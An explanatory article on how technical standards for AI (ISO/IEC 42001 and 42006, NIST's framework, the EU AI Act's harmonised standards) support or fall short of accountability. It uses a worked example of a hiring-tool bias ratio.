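# Technical standards for AI systems and their role in accountability

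## What technical standards are and how they support accountability

A technical standard is a published specification of requirements, methods or terms. Some standards apply to products, such as screws, aircraft parts or Wi-Fi routers, and others apply to how an organisation works. Committees of companies, engineers, officials and other interested parties usually write them by consensus, and following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

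Since the early 2020s, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and similar bodies have published standards for artificial intelligence (AI) that cover terminology, risk management and testing. Lawmakers, especially in the European Union, rely on these standards to turn broad legal duties into tasks that engineers can carry out and inspectors can check. Supporters hope that standards will make it easier to hold accountable the companies that build and use AI systems. Whether they do depends on what a given standard contains and who acts when a company does not meet it.

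*Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2016), the Office of Management and Budget's rules on the US government's use of standards, covers definitions, test methods, performance specifications and management practices. It excludes codes of ethics and professional standards of personal conduct. Under that definition, a company's published AI principles are not a technical standard.

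### Four kinds of standard

The AI Standards Hub, a British information service, puts product testing and performance requirements in one category. For accountability it helps to pull them apart, because a committee can describe a test in great detail and never settle which result is good enough. That gives four kinds:

- a vocabulary standard fixes what terms mean;
- a process standard sets out what an organisation must do;
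- a test-method standard sets out how to measure a property;
- a performance standard sets the result a system must achieve, and its threshold is the value that counts as a pass.

For example, an employer that receives thousands of job applications a year might use a tool to score and rank them, and its recruiters might interview only the applicants near the top. The table gives one invented requirement of each kind.

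| Kind | Requirement for the ranking tool | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Selection rate" means the number of applicants in a group whom the tool shortlists, divided by all applicants in that group. | Whether two providers' published rates count the same people |
| Process | Before each release the provider shall assess the risk that the tool disadvantages any group, record the result and name the manager who approved the release. | Whether a dated, signed record exists for the version now in use |
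| Test method | The tester shall run the tool on at least 4,000 past applications and report the lowest group's selection rate divided by the highest group's, with a 95% confidence interval. | Whether a second tester gets about the same ratio |
| Performance | That ratio shall be at least 0.80. | Whether the tool passes |

Suppose the tester uses 2,000 applications from men and 2,000 from women, and the tool shortlists 600 of the men and 420 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70, and the tool fails.

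This result depends on vocabulary, which looks like the dullest of the four. Suppose an automatic filter for minimum qualifications removed 200 of the men and 600 of the women before the ranking began. A provider that counts only the people who got past the filter would divide 600 by 1,800 for men and 420 by 1,400 for women, get 33% and 30%, and report a ratio of 0.90. The tool would now pass, even though neither it nor the applicants had changed.

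The test method also fixes the sample size, because this affects how precise the result is. With 200 men and 200 women and the same proportions, the 95% confidence interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.50 to 0.99, so the tester cannot tell a bad tool from an acceptable one. With 2,000 of each, it runs from about 0.63 to 0.78, entirely below the threshold. Among existing test-method standards for AI, *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists one from ISO and IEC for measuring how well a system classifies and one from the engineering association IEEE for the robustness of image recognition. A test result alone does not determine whether a tool is acceptable. New York City's hiring-tool law, for instance, requires employers to publish ratios like this one but does not require them to reach any particular value.

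Choosing a threshold is different from measuring a result against it. The Office of Management and Budget tells US agencies that mainly empirical standards for terms and test methods ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards with less objective content. In the example, anyone can redo the division that yields 0.70, but a committee that picks 0.80 over 0.90 has decided how much inequality between groups to tolerate. The 0.80 figure itself comes from US federal agencies rather than a standards committee. They adopted it in 1978 as the "four-fifths rule" in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination.

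A performance standard also leaves the provider free to choose the means, whereas a prescriptive standard dictates the design. US agencies must prefer performance standards where feasible. For the ranking tool, a prescriptive requirement might forbid the use of an applicant's postcode. Such a ban is easy to check, but the tool may still favour one group through other data that correlate with postcode. Under the process requirement in the table, a provider could assess the risk, record it, sign the form and still release a tool with a ratio of 0.70.

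### Wording and scope

The verb in a standard's sentence determines whether the sentence is binding. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" only a possibility. Drafters also label each clause as normative (part of what a user of the standard must meet) or informative (background). If the process requirement above used "should" instead of "shall", a provider could skip the risk assessment and still truthfully claim to follow the standard.

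Standards also differ in scope. A general, or horizontal, standard applies to AI systems in every field, while a sectoral standard applies to a single field such as medicine or recruitment. Bisconti and Galisai argue that general standards cannot contain meaningful thresholds because tolerance for error varies too much between fields. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that helps doctors diagnose. They propose that general standards define the methods and records, and that sectoral standards build on them by setting the thresholds. For the ranking tool, the general standard would require the provider to measure differences between groups, and a recruitment standard would specify the groups and set the 0.80 threshold. This division is sensible, but until somebody writes the recruitment standard, a provider can meet every general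 requirement without having to meet a numerical threshold.

### The four links of accountability

ISO defines an accountable party as one that must answer for its actions, decisions and performance and is "potentially sanctionable". The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources adopts this wording for AI in its *Terms and definitions*. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) describes an agent as accountable when a person or body, which he calls a forum, can demand information about its actions, discuss the answer with it, and punish it if the answer is not good enough. One of his examples is Magna Carta, which in 1215 allowed 25 elected barons to confront the king of England and use force if he offered no redress. Kun accepts that the agent could be an AI system, but standards bind organisations, so the provider of the ranking tool, or the employer that uses it, has to answer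 for it.

Accountability also requires a norm to judge the answer against. Kun compares his model with a seven-stage account of AI auditing by Ojewale and colleagues, in which auditors settle their principles and norms near the start. He finds that this stage informs every step of his own model but does not correspond to any single one. For technical standards, setting norms should be a separate step. Accountability then has four linked parts: a stated norm, evidence about what happened, an independent check of that evidence, and a consequence for falling short.

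The ranking tool shows what goes wrong when a link is missing. Without a norm, the provider can publish its ratio of 0.70 and defend it, since nobody agreed beforehand that 0.70 was too low. Without records of past rankings, nobody can apply even a clear norm. A rejected applicant may suspect the tool but has no evidence, and an inspector has only the provider's word. The independent check matters most when the records are plentiful and misleading. The provider that reached 0.90 by leaving out 800 filtered applicants had evidence, and only someone outside its control who recounts the applicants is likely to object. Finally, if an auditor recounts and publishes the 0.70 but the employer carries on as before, the public is better informed but nobody has been held accountable. Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction, but adds that punishment is only a tool and the aim is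 a better system next time.

Standards are much better at supplying the norms, records and tests that accountability requires than at supplying consequences. A performance standard sets a norm for the tool, and a process standard sets a norm for the company's conduct and provides many of the records. A test method lets an outsider repeat the measurement. Consequences nearly always have to come from buyers, regulators or courts. In Kun's example, makers of Wi-Fi equipment submit to testing because customers will not buy a hotspot that works with only some of their devices, and carmakers accept inspection because the law compels them. He judged in 2025 that neither market pressure nor law was yet strong enough to do the same reliably for AI.

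### Who checks whom

The terms for checking whether something meets a standard come from ISO/IEC's vocabulary standard, *Conformity assessment* (2020). Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something meets specified requirements, and its name depends on who does it.

When the provider tests its own ranking tool, it carries out a self-assessment, or first-party assessment, and the signed statement that follows is a declaration. The assessment is still first-party if the provider hires a consultant and controls the consultant's work. An employer that tests the tool before buying it carries out a second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the outcome. ISO/IEC also classes regulators and consumer groups as second parties. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the outcome. Certification is a third party's written statement that a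 product or management system meets a standard.

ISO and IEC use "audit" for any objective process of gathering information and judging how far requirements are met, including a company's internal audits. Here it refers more narrowly to an independent assessment of a system or organisation against stated expectations, made to hold someone to account. An audit can end in a certificate, or in a critical report and no certificate. In either case, the auditor needs the expectations in writing before starting.

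ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and reviews by which an organisation controls its work. A provider certified under the standard has shown an outside body that its procedures meet it, but the provider's ranking tool could still have a ratio of 0.70. To learn about the tool itself, a buyer would need a certificate, or at least a test report, that covers it.

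Certifiers can impose one sanction themselves, which is to suspend or withdraw a certificate when its holder no longer meets the requirements. They repeat their checks from time to time, a process called surveillance. How much a suspension or withdrawal harms the holder depends on whether anyone was relying on the certificate.

Certifiers also have to be checked. Accreditation is official recognition that a certifying or testing body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. AI now has a standard for this purpose, ISO/IEC 42006, which was published in 2025 and sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It is included in *International Standards on AI*, a list from OIML, the international body for legal metrology. In the United States, ANAB is one of the organisations that accredit certifiers. A single international organisation sits above the national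 accreditation bodies. According to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, it took over on 1 January 2026 from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and its counterpart for laboratories. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another rather than relying on this organisation to inspect them, and IAF (2025) describes this practice as the basis of confidence in the whole arrangement.

A certifier checks the provider, an accreditation body checks the certifier, and other accreditation bodies check the accreditation body. Each check is further removed from the ranking tool. Accreditation can show that a certifier is competent to judge a provider against a standard, but if the standard contains no threshold, the certifier checks only procedures.

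### How a voluntary document gains force

ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. Any contractual or legal force has to come from outside the document, which can happen in several ways.

A standard becomes binding most directly when a legislature or agency cites it in a rule, because everyone under the rule must then follow it. US federal agencies must use consensus standards instead of government-made ones in regulation and purchasing, unless this would conflict with the law or be impractical. The Office of Management and Budget stresses that the agency still decides how much risk is acceptable. World Trade Organization rules similarly require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, except where these would be ineffective or inappropriate. However, copyright often protects the text of a cited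 standard, so people may have to pay to read a rule that binds them. A cited edition can also stay in force after the committee has replaced it. US agencies are supposed to review such references every three to five years, which is a long time for a ranking tool that its provider retrains every few months.

EU law uses a softer mechanism. European standards bodies write a harmonised standard at the European Commission's request to support a particular EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU AI Act relies on this for high-risk AI systems, including hiring tools. The provider still has to comply with the law, but, as Bisconti and Galisai put it, the burden of evidence shifts. The provider can point to a shared method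 that others have already judged adequate instead of defending its own line by line. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to provisions of the law, and if the mapping is vague, the presumption is weaker and lawsuits are more likely.

A government can also offer a legal defence to those who follow a document in good faith, but that defence lasts only as long as the government keeps the document in effect. In 1979, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US federal agency for job discrimination, issued guidelines on affirmative action. Employers could defend themselves against discrimination claims by showing that they had relied on the guidelines. These were not a technical standard, but the mechanism is the same. The EEOC withdrew the guidelines with effect from 6 July 2026, which also ended the defence, according to the law firm Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative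 Action Guidelines* (2026).

The four-fifths rule is losing its official backing too. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretations of discrimination law, including the Uniform Guidelines, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the statute. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* then described withdrawal as close, and *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, from the minor trade site TrustList, reports a 2–1 vote for it on 8 December. The statute itself still applies to hiring tools, and according to the National Law Review, the EEOC had indicated that its move would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. An auditor can still compute the ratio of 0.70, but its legal consequences are much less clear.

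Contracts can attach consequences to a failed test without legislation. The employer can write the 0.80 requirement, the test method and a right to cancel into its agreement with the provider, so that both sides accept the consequence in advance. Governments can do this on a large scale because they buy so much. Under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, participating governments should, where appropriate, specify what they buy in terms of performance and base the specification on international standards where these exist.

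A standard can be used in court even if no law or contract mentions it. In a negligence case, the court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and either side may offer a standard as evidence of what reasonable care looks like. A provider that ignored a well-known test for bias will find that hard to justify, while one that ran the test has a good argument, though not immunity. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the classic American case on common practice, two tugs without working radio receivers missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Some tugs carried working radios at the time, but this was not yet general practice. The court still held the owners liable because an entire industry can take less care than is reasonable. A court could likewise hold a provider liable even if it met a weak AI standard.

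## The bodies that write AI standards and what they have published

Most general standards for AI come from one committee, SC 42, which ISO and IEC run together. It first met in April 2018. At the end of 2020, ISO listed six published standards from the committee and 22 in development. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet from Portail Qualité, lists 44 published and 48 in development as of July 2026. Several other bodies write documents for AI, and they differ in who votes and in how binding the documents are.

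### How a document passes through SC 42

The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States and SAC for China. Companies cannot vote, but their employees can take part as experts nominated by the national bodies. Each national body decides its position domestically. In Britain, a committee called ART/1 does this. BSI's *ART/1* lists 110 documents in progress, because the committee also follows European work and writes British documents.

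The United States provides the chair and the secretariat. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee, lists working-group leaders from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. Outside organisations can join as liaisons, which can read and comment on drafts but not vote. ISO lists Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation as liaisons, so consumers and workers are represented, though with less power than national bodies have.

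A document starts as a proposal, and the members vote on whether to take it on. A working group then writes a draft, the committee comments on it, and the national bodies vote on the revised text. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO then publishes it as an International Standard. If the subject is still developing, the committee may instead produce a technical specification (TS), which needs less agreement. A committee can also produce a technical report, which only gives information.

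Writing these standards takes years. SC 42 set up an advisory group on AI management systems in October 2019, approved a study justifying the project in April 2020 and approved a project plan that October. The finished standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. Amendments are slow too. The committee's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, was published in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) allowed 36 months for its first amendment, with publication due in October 2026. Four years is tolerable for a standard on how to run a company, since good management practice changes slowly, but a numerical threshold for a particular kind of model would probably be out of date before the final vote.

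### The other bodies

At IEEE, which is based in the United States, individuals or companies, rather than countries, vote on standards. A draft passes if at least 75% of the voting group return a ballot and 75% of those who vote approve it. IEEE's 7000 series grew out of concern about ethics in engineering. The first in the series, IEEE 7000-2021, sets out a process for design teams to identify the values that a system affects and turn them into engineering requirements.

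The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, though companies can also join. It calls its standards Recommendations, and most of its AI documents concern telecoms networks. ETSI, the European telecoms standards institute, has companies as direct members and has concentrated on security. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that ETSI is also writing seventeen standards for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, covering products such as operating systems, browsers and firewalls.

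The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Department of Commerce. It publishes guidance and measurement methods but cannot fine anyone.

Several national committees write AI standards in China. An AI subcommittee of TC 28, the information technology committee, mirrors SC 42. TC 260, the cybersecurity committee, has written the main documents on generative AI, some with numerical test requirements. In late 2024 the industry ministry also set up its own AI committee. Chinese standards with the prefix "GB" are mandatory, and those with the prefix "GB/T" are recommended.

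Industry consortia are faster because they need agreement only among their own members. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity writes a specification for attaching a signed record of origin to images and other media. MLCommons, which is also a liaison of SC 42, builds shared tests of AI models. In 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools, and a year later handed it to a Linux Foundation body. Most of this work makes products compatible. Companies have a commercial reason to agree on that, but less reason to agree on a test that some of them would fail.

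### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

ISO/IEC 42001 is the first international standard for AI management systems. ISO (2023) sells its 51 pages for 225 Swiss francs and describes it as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation rather than a look at the details of specific applications. India has adopted the text unchanged, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024). Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and for the provider of the ranking tool they would work roughly like this:

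- Clause 4: the provider works out who has a stake in its AI systems and what they require, and decides which parts of the company the management system covers.
- Clause 5: top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibility for carrying it out.
- Clause 6: the provider assesses risks, chooses measures against them and sets objectives.
- Clause 7: it supplies money, competent staff and controlled documents.
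- Clause 8: it puts the plans into practice and repeats the assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes.
- Clause 9: it monitors results, audits itself and reports to top management.
- Clause 10: when something goes wrong, it corrects the fault, looks for the cause and checks that the remedy worked.

Clause 6 contains most of the substance. The provider first writes criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then assesses each risk by its likelihood and its consequences for the company, individuals and society. A separate impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Next, the provider chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk, and compares them with the list in Annex A to check for omissions. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies every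 inclusion and exclusion. Finally, a designated manager approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

Annex A contains 38 controls in nine groups: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for outsiders, use, and relations with suppliers and customers. Many of them are about records. For example, the provider documents where its data came from and keeps event logs at least while the system is in use. Others give staff a way to report concerns and outsiders a way to report harm.

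A company can leave out any of the 38 controls if it gives a reason. Annex B explains how to carry them out, mostly in sentences with "should", and a company does not have to justify ignoring that advice.

The standard sets no limit on how large a risk can be. The provider of the ranking tool, which has a ratio of 0.70, could set 0.65 as the lowest acceptable value, test the tool, file the result and conform. The provider also doesn't have to make fairness an objective, since Annex B lists it only as an example of one a company might choose.

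The provider's freedom has limits. Its policy must commit it to meeting applicable requirements, so if a law or a customer's contract required 0.80, that requirement would become part of the management system. The impact assessment must also consider groups of people, which makes it hard to overlook the difference between men and women entirely. But an applicant may never see that assessment, because the provider decides which interested parties can receive the results.

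A large company can limit its ISO/IEC 42001 management system to one division, and the standard's requirements then apply only there. A buyer who sees a certificate should check that its scope includes the product on offer. European bodies adopted the standard as EN ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026, according to Slovenia's standards institute, SIST (2026), but adoption alone does not give it a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act.

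### What a certifier inspects

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces the requirements of both standards.

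The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the certifier reads the documents that describe the management system, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and judges whether the client is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditors check whether the client follows its own policies, objectives and procedures by interviewing staff, watching them work and sampling records. If the provider's procedure is to hold back any version of the ranking tool with a ratio below 0.65, the auditors might pick a few releases and look for the test results and the manager's approval. Releasing a version with a ratio of 0.60 would be a nonconformity. The auditors could ask for a new test, but the methods on the checklist don't include running the tool.

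A major nonconformity blocks the certificate until the certifier has verified the correction. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two and a recertification audit in the third. The certifier can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint, and it must suspend the certificate if the client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements. A yearly visit suits a company with stable procedures. If the provider retrains its tool every few months, it will replace several versions between visits, and the auditors can examine only the provider's records of them.

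Before the audit, the client says which information it will withhold as confidential, which can include source code and raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it cannot, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. The audit report goes to the client, and what the auditors learned stays confidential unless the client agrees to disclosure or the law requires it. Anyone can ask whether a certificate is valid and, as a rule, what it covers, but an applicant rejected by the client's AI system has no right to read the findings. The management system produces plenty of evidence and an independent body checks some of it, but the people affected see almost none.

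ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter about certifiers. They may not advise their certification clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. They may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if the audits are called "inspections". They may not outsource audits to another organisation, and they need insurance or similar cover in proportion to the client's turnover. The client still chooses the certifier and pays its fees.

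Each auditor needs university-level education or training, four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training in auditing. They also need recent experience of at least ten audit days or three audits of management systems. A team leader should have trained under someone who has done three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because hardly anyone had audited AI management systems before, information security audits count instead for up to two years after the year of publication. The team as a whole must understand the client's technology. One year of AI work is probably enough to tell whether a company followed its procedure, but it seems too little to judge whether the company's test of a large language model was any good.

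The final draft from ISO (2025) bases the length of the audit largely on the number of people involved in the AI system's life cycle, and then applies adjustments. A small company might therefore start from a short audit time even if its tool ranks millions of applicants.

The certificate must state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. A company that wants a mark on the ranking tool needs a separate product certification scheme, which could take the management certificate into account. SC 42 is working on guidance for designing such schemes, numbered ISO/IEC 42007.

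### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress told it to develop one. The framework is voluntary, free and open to any organisation. It is guidance from a government agency rather than a consensus standard, but companies use it for much the same purpose as ISO/IEC 42001. It has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a desirable outcome, such as documented roles or regular monitoring.

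The Govern function covers the whole organisation. The organisation writes policies, keeps an inventory of its AI systems, trains staff and makes clear who is responsible for what. It also plans for problems with suppliers and for retiring systems safely. NIST intends Govern to apply throughout the other three functions.

In Map, an organization establishes what a system is for and whom it could affect. An employer that wants to use the ranking tool would describe the jobs, the applicants and the recruiters who will read the scores, and write down how much risk it will accept. At this point it ought to notice the automatic filter that removes 800 applicants before the ranking starts.

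Measure is the testing function. The employer picks metrics for the main risks it has mapped and evaluates the tool for qualities such as reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness. The employer also documents what it could not measure. The framework recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the tool, and asking the people affected for feedback.

In Manage, the employer decides whether to go ahead with the tool. It ranks the remaining risks, prepares responses and makes sure somebody can switch the tool off. It then monitors the tool in use and tells affected people about incidents. With a ratio of 0.70, the employer could demand a better version, restrict the tool to a few jobs, or accept the result and explain why.

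All three responses are compatible with the framework, since NIST lets each organisation decide its own risk tolerance and sets no threshold for passing. There is also no official certificate, so a company that claims to follow the framework cannot fail an audit the way a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can. Outsiders have little besides the company's own documents to hold it to.

NIST published a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024, with twelve risks and more than 200 suggested actions. Legislators can give such guidance some legal force. Texas's AI law, in effect since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with that profile or a similar framework. But a new administration can change a government framework, as it can the EEOC guidelines. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025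 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

### Twelve other documents

The table covers twelve more documents, a selection of prominent general ones from each kind of public or professional body. The selection favours measurement, grading and labelling because documents on these subjects are most likely to contain thresholds. Standards for cars, aircraft and medical devices come later, as do the documents written for the EU AI Act. Portail Qualité and BSI give the status of several of the SC 42 documents, and Agarwal and Nene describe most of the test and rating methods.

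| Document | Date and status | Kind | Certification | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, concepts and terms | 2022; amendment planned | Vocabulary | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 12792, taxonomy of transparency | 2025 | Vocabulary | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management | 2023 | Process, guidance only | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | 2025 | Process, guidance only | No | No |
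| ISO/IEC TS 4213, classification performance | 2022; new edition in development in July 2026 | Test method | Test report only | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, robustness of neural networks | 2023 | Test method | Test report only | No |
| IEEE 7001, transparency of autonomous systems | 2021 | Graded levels | An assessor can assign a level | No |
| IEEE 3129, robustness of image recognition | 2023 | Test method | Test report only | No |
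| ITU-T Y.3162, intelligence of network management | 2024 | Graded levels | An assessor can assign a level | No |
| TEC 57050, fairness rating (India) | 2023 | Test method and rating | Yes | Chosen case by case |
| ETSI TS 104 223, security of AI | 2025; later the basis of a European standard | Process | Outsiders can assess conformity | No |
| GB 45438, labels on AI-generated content (China) | 2025; mandatory since September 2025 | Performance, for the label | Law enforces it | Yes |

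Judging by their stated purposes, one of the twelve standards, China's labelling standard, sets a fixed threshold. It requires, for example, that the text of a visible label on an image be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. An inspector can check this by measuring the label and the image, but the threshold does not cover whether the image is accurate or harmful. None of the twelve sets a minimum for how well an AI system must behave.

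Several standards come close. IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for different audiences, such as users and accident investigators, so a buyer could demand a particular level in a contract. Under India's fairness standard, from the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the assessor examines the risk of bias, sets thresholds for that system, and then tests it. For the ranking tool, someone would have to choose between 0.70 and 0.80 before seeing the result. This is an improvement on ISO/IEC 42001, which lets the provider set the threshold, although two assessors could still choose different values for similar tools.

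The test method in ISO/IEC TS 4213 is useful even though it sets no threshold. It covers classification, such as sorting applications into suitable and unsuitable. If only 5% of applicants are suitable, a tool that labels every applicant unsuitable is 95% accurate, and its provider could advertise that figure. A shared method for choosing and reporting measures makes such a misleading claim easier to spot. The new edition extends the method to other tasks, including recommendation, which is closer to what a ranking tool does.

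Thresholds are scarce in the sample, even though the selection favours them. Twelve documents cannot represent everything that SC 42 and the other bodies have written, and a search through narrower documents would no doubt find more thresholds.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

Almost all of these documents are written for systems that produce a score, a label or a text for a person to use. But an AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using outside tools such as email or a company's database. A recruiting agent might rank the applicants, write to the unsuccessful ones and book interviews with the rest before anyone looks at the ranking.

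In February 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. The centre wants to support industry-led standards and American participation in international bodies, encourage open protocols that let agents work together, and fund research into agent security and identity.

By April 2026 this had produced consultations, but no standard that a company could conform to. The centre had asked the public for information on how attackers can hijack agents and how developers can defend them. NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper on identity and authorisation, and the initiative had announced listening sessions on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI.

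The concept paper matters most for accountability because it covers how an organisation can identify an agent, limit what it may do, and keep a record that ties each action to the person who authorised it. If the recruiting agent rejects an applicant by mistake, an investigator needs that record to determine whether the employer, the agent's provider or the supplier of the underlying model is responsible.

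## The European standards for high-risk AI

The EU AI Act places its main duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. Some of these systems are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Others have sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and border control. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and leaves the technical detail to European standards. General-purpose AI models come under separate rules, with a code of practice.

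Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system and to reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who makes that judgement. Under Article 10, training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. Articles 11 to 14 cover technical documentation, logs, instructions for the organisations that use the system, and human oversight. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the company itself to have a quality management system.

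The provider of the ranking tool still cannot tell from any of this whether a ratio of 0.70 is good enough. Article 9 requires tests against thresholds that are set in advance and suit the system's purpose, but it doesn't specify their values or who sets them.

The European Commission starts the process with a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and their members, the national standards bodies of 34 countries, comment and vote. The Commission then compares the finished text with the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and advise on the law, but that it has no power over the technical content. It can refuse to cite a standard, in which case following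 that standard gives no presumption of conformity. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

According to its published answers on AI standards, the European Commission has asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. All ten are general, and nobody has asked CEN and CENELEC for a standard specifically on hiring tools.

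### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for the standards in 2023, before lawmakers had settled the text of the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC could not fix these problems in two months and missed the deadline. Later that year, the Commission replaced its request with an amended version to match the final Act.

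A European draft standard normally goes through two votes. In the first, called the enquiry, national bodies vote and comment. The committee then revises the draft, and the national bodies vote again. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced that the AI drafts could skip the second vote if the first was positive, and that they hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Without the second vote, national bodies cannot reject the revised text.

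This shortcut saves time only after the enquiry, but most of the delay to at least two drafts came earlier. The catalogue entry for CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft on logging, gives 12 February 2025 as the due date for the enquiry, but the draft reached that stage on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months late. CEN's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, was due to reach it on 27 August 2025 and did so on 7 May 2026.

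In July 2026 the EU postponed the deadlines. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the late standards as one reason and member states' delays in setting up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements as another. The requirements for Annex III systems, including hiring tools, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

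The Commission originally proposed to tie the start of these duties to the availability of standards, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. If the remaining draft standards are delayed again and miss those dates, the duties will begin without them.

A further delay applies to systems already on the market. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The provider of the ranking tool could release it in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged to private employers for years. A provider that retrains its tool every few months will need to know how much retraining counts as a significant design change.

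Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission adopt its own requirements, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline, or deliver standards that do too little to protect fundamental rights. It can do this only if no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. A provider that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write common specifications at that stage, and that it might fill the gap with guidance. Guidance is easier to produce, but following it gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate.

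### EN 18286 on quality management

The first standard to be completed was EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The catalogue entry for CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so this standard apparently did not take the shortcut. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The standard is about how a company organises its work, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that it "changes everything" is an overstatement.

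CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft, is public and shows how the standard works, although the final edition differs in numbering and some wording. Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions. The most telling definition is that of quality, which means fulfilling regulatory requirements, whereas quality in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, includes what customers expect. The ranking tool's quality in the European sense therefore doesn't depend on whether employers like how quickly it fills vacancies.

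Clause 4 asks the provider to identify the legal requirements for its AI systems, decide which systems the management system covers, and write a strategy for compliance. For each of the Act's requirements on the system itself, the provider picks one or more of four routes:

- a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal;
- a common specification;
- another standard;
- a technical solution of its own, or one that an industry body recommends.

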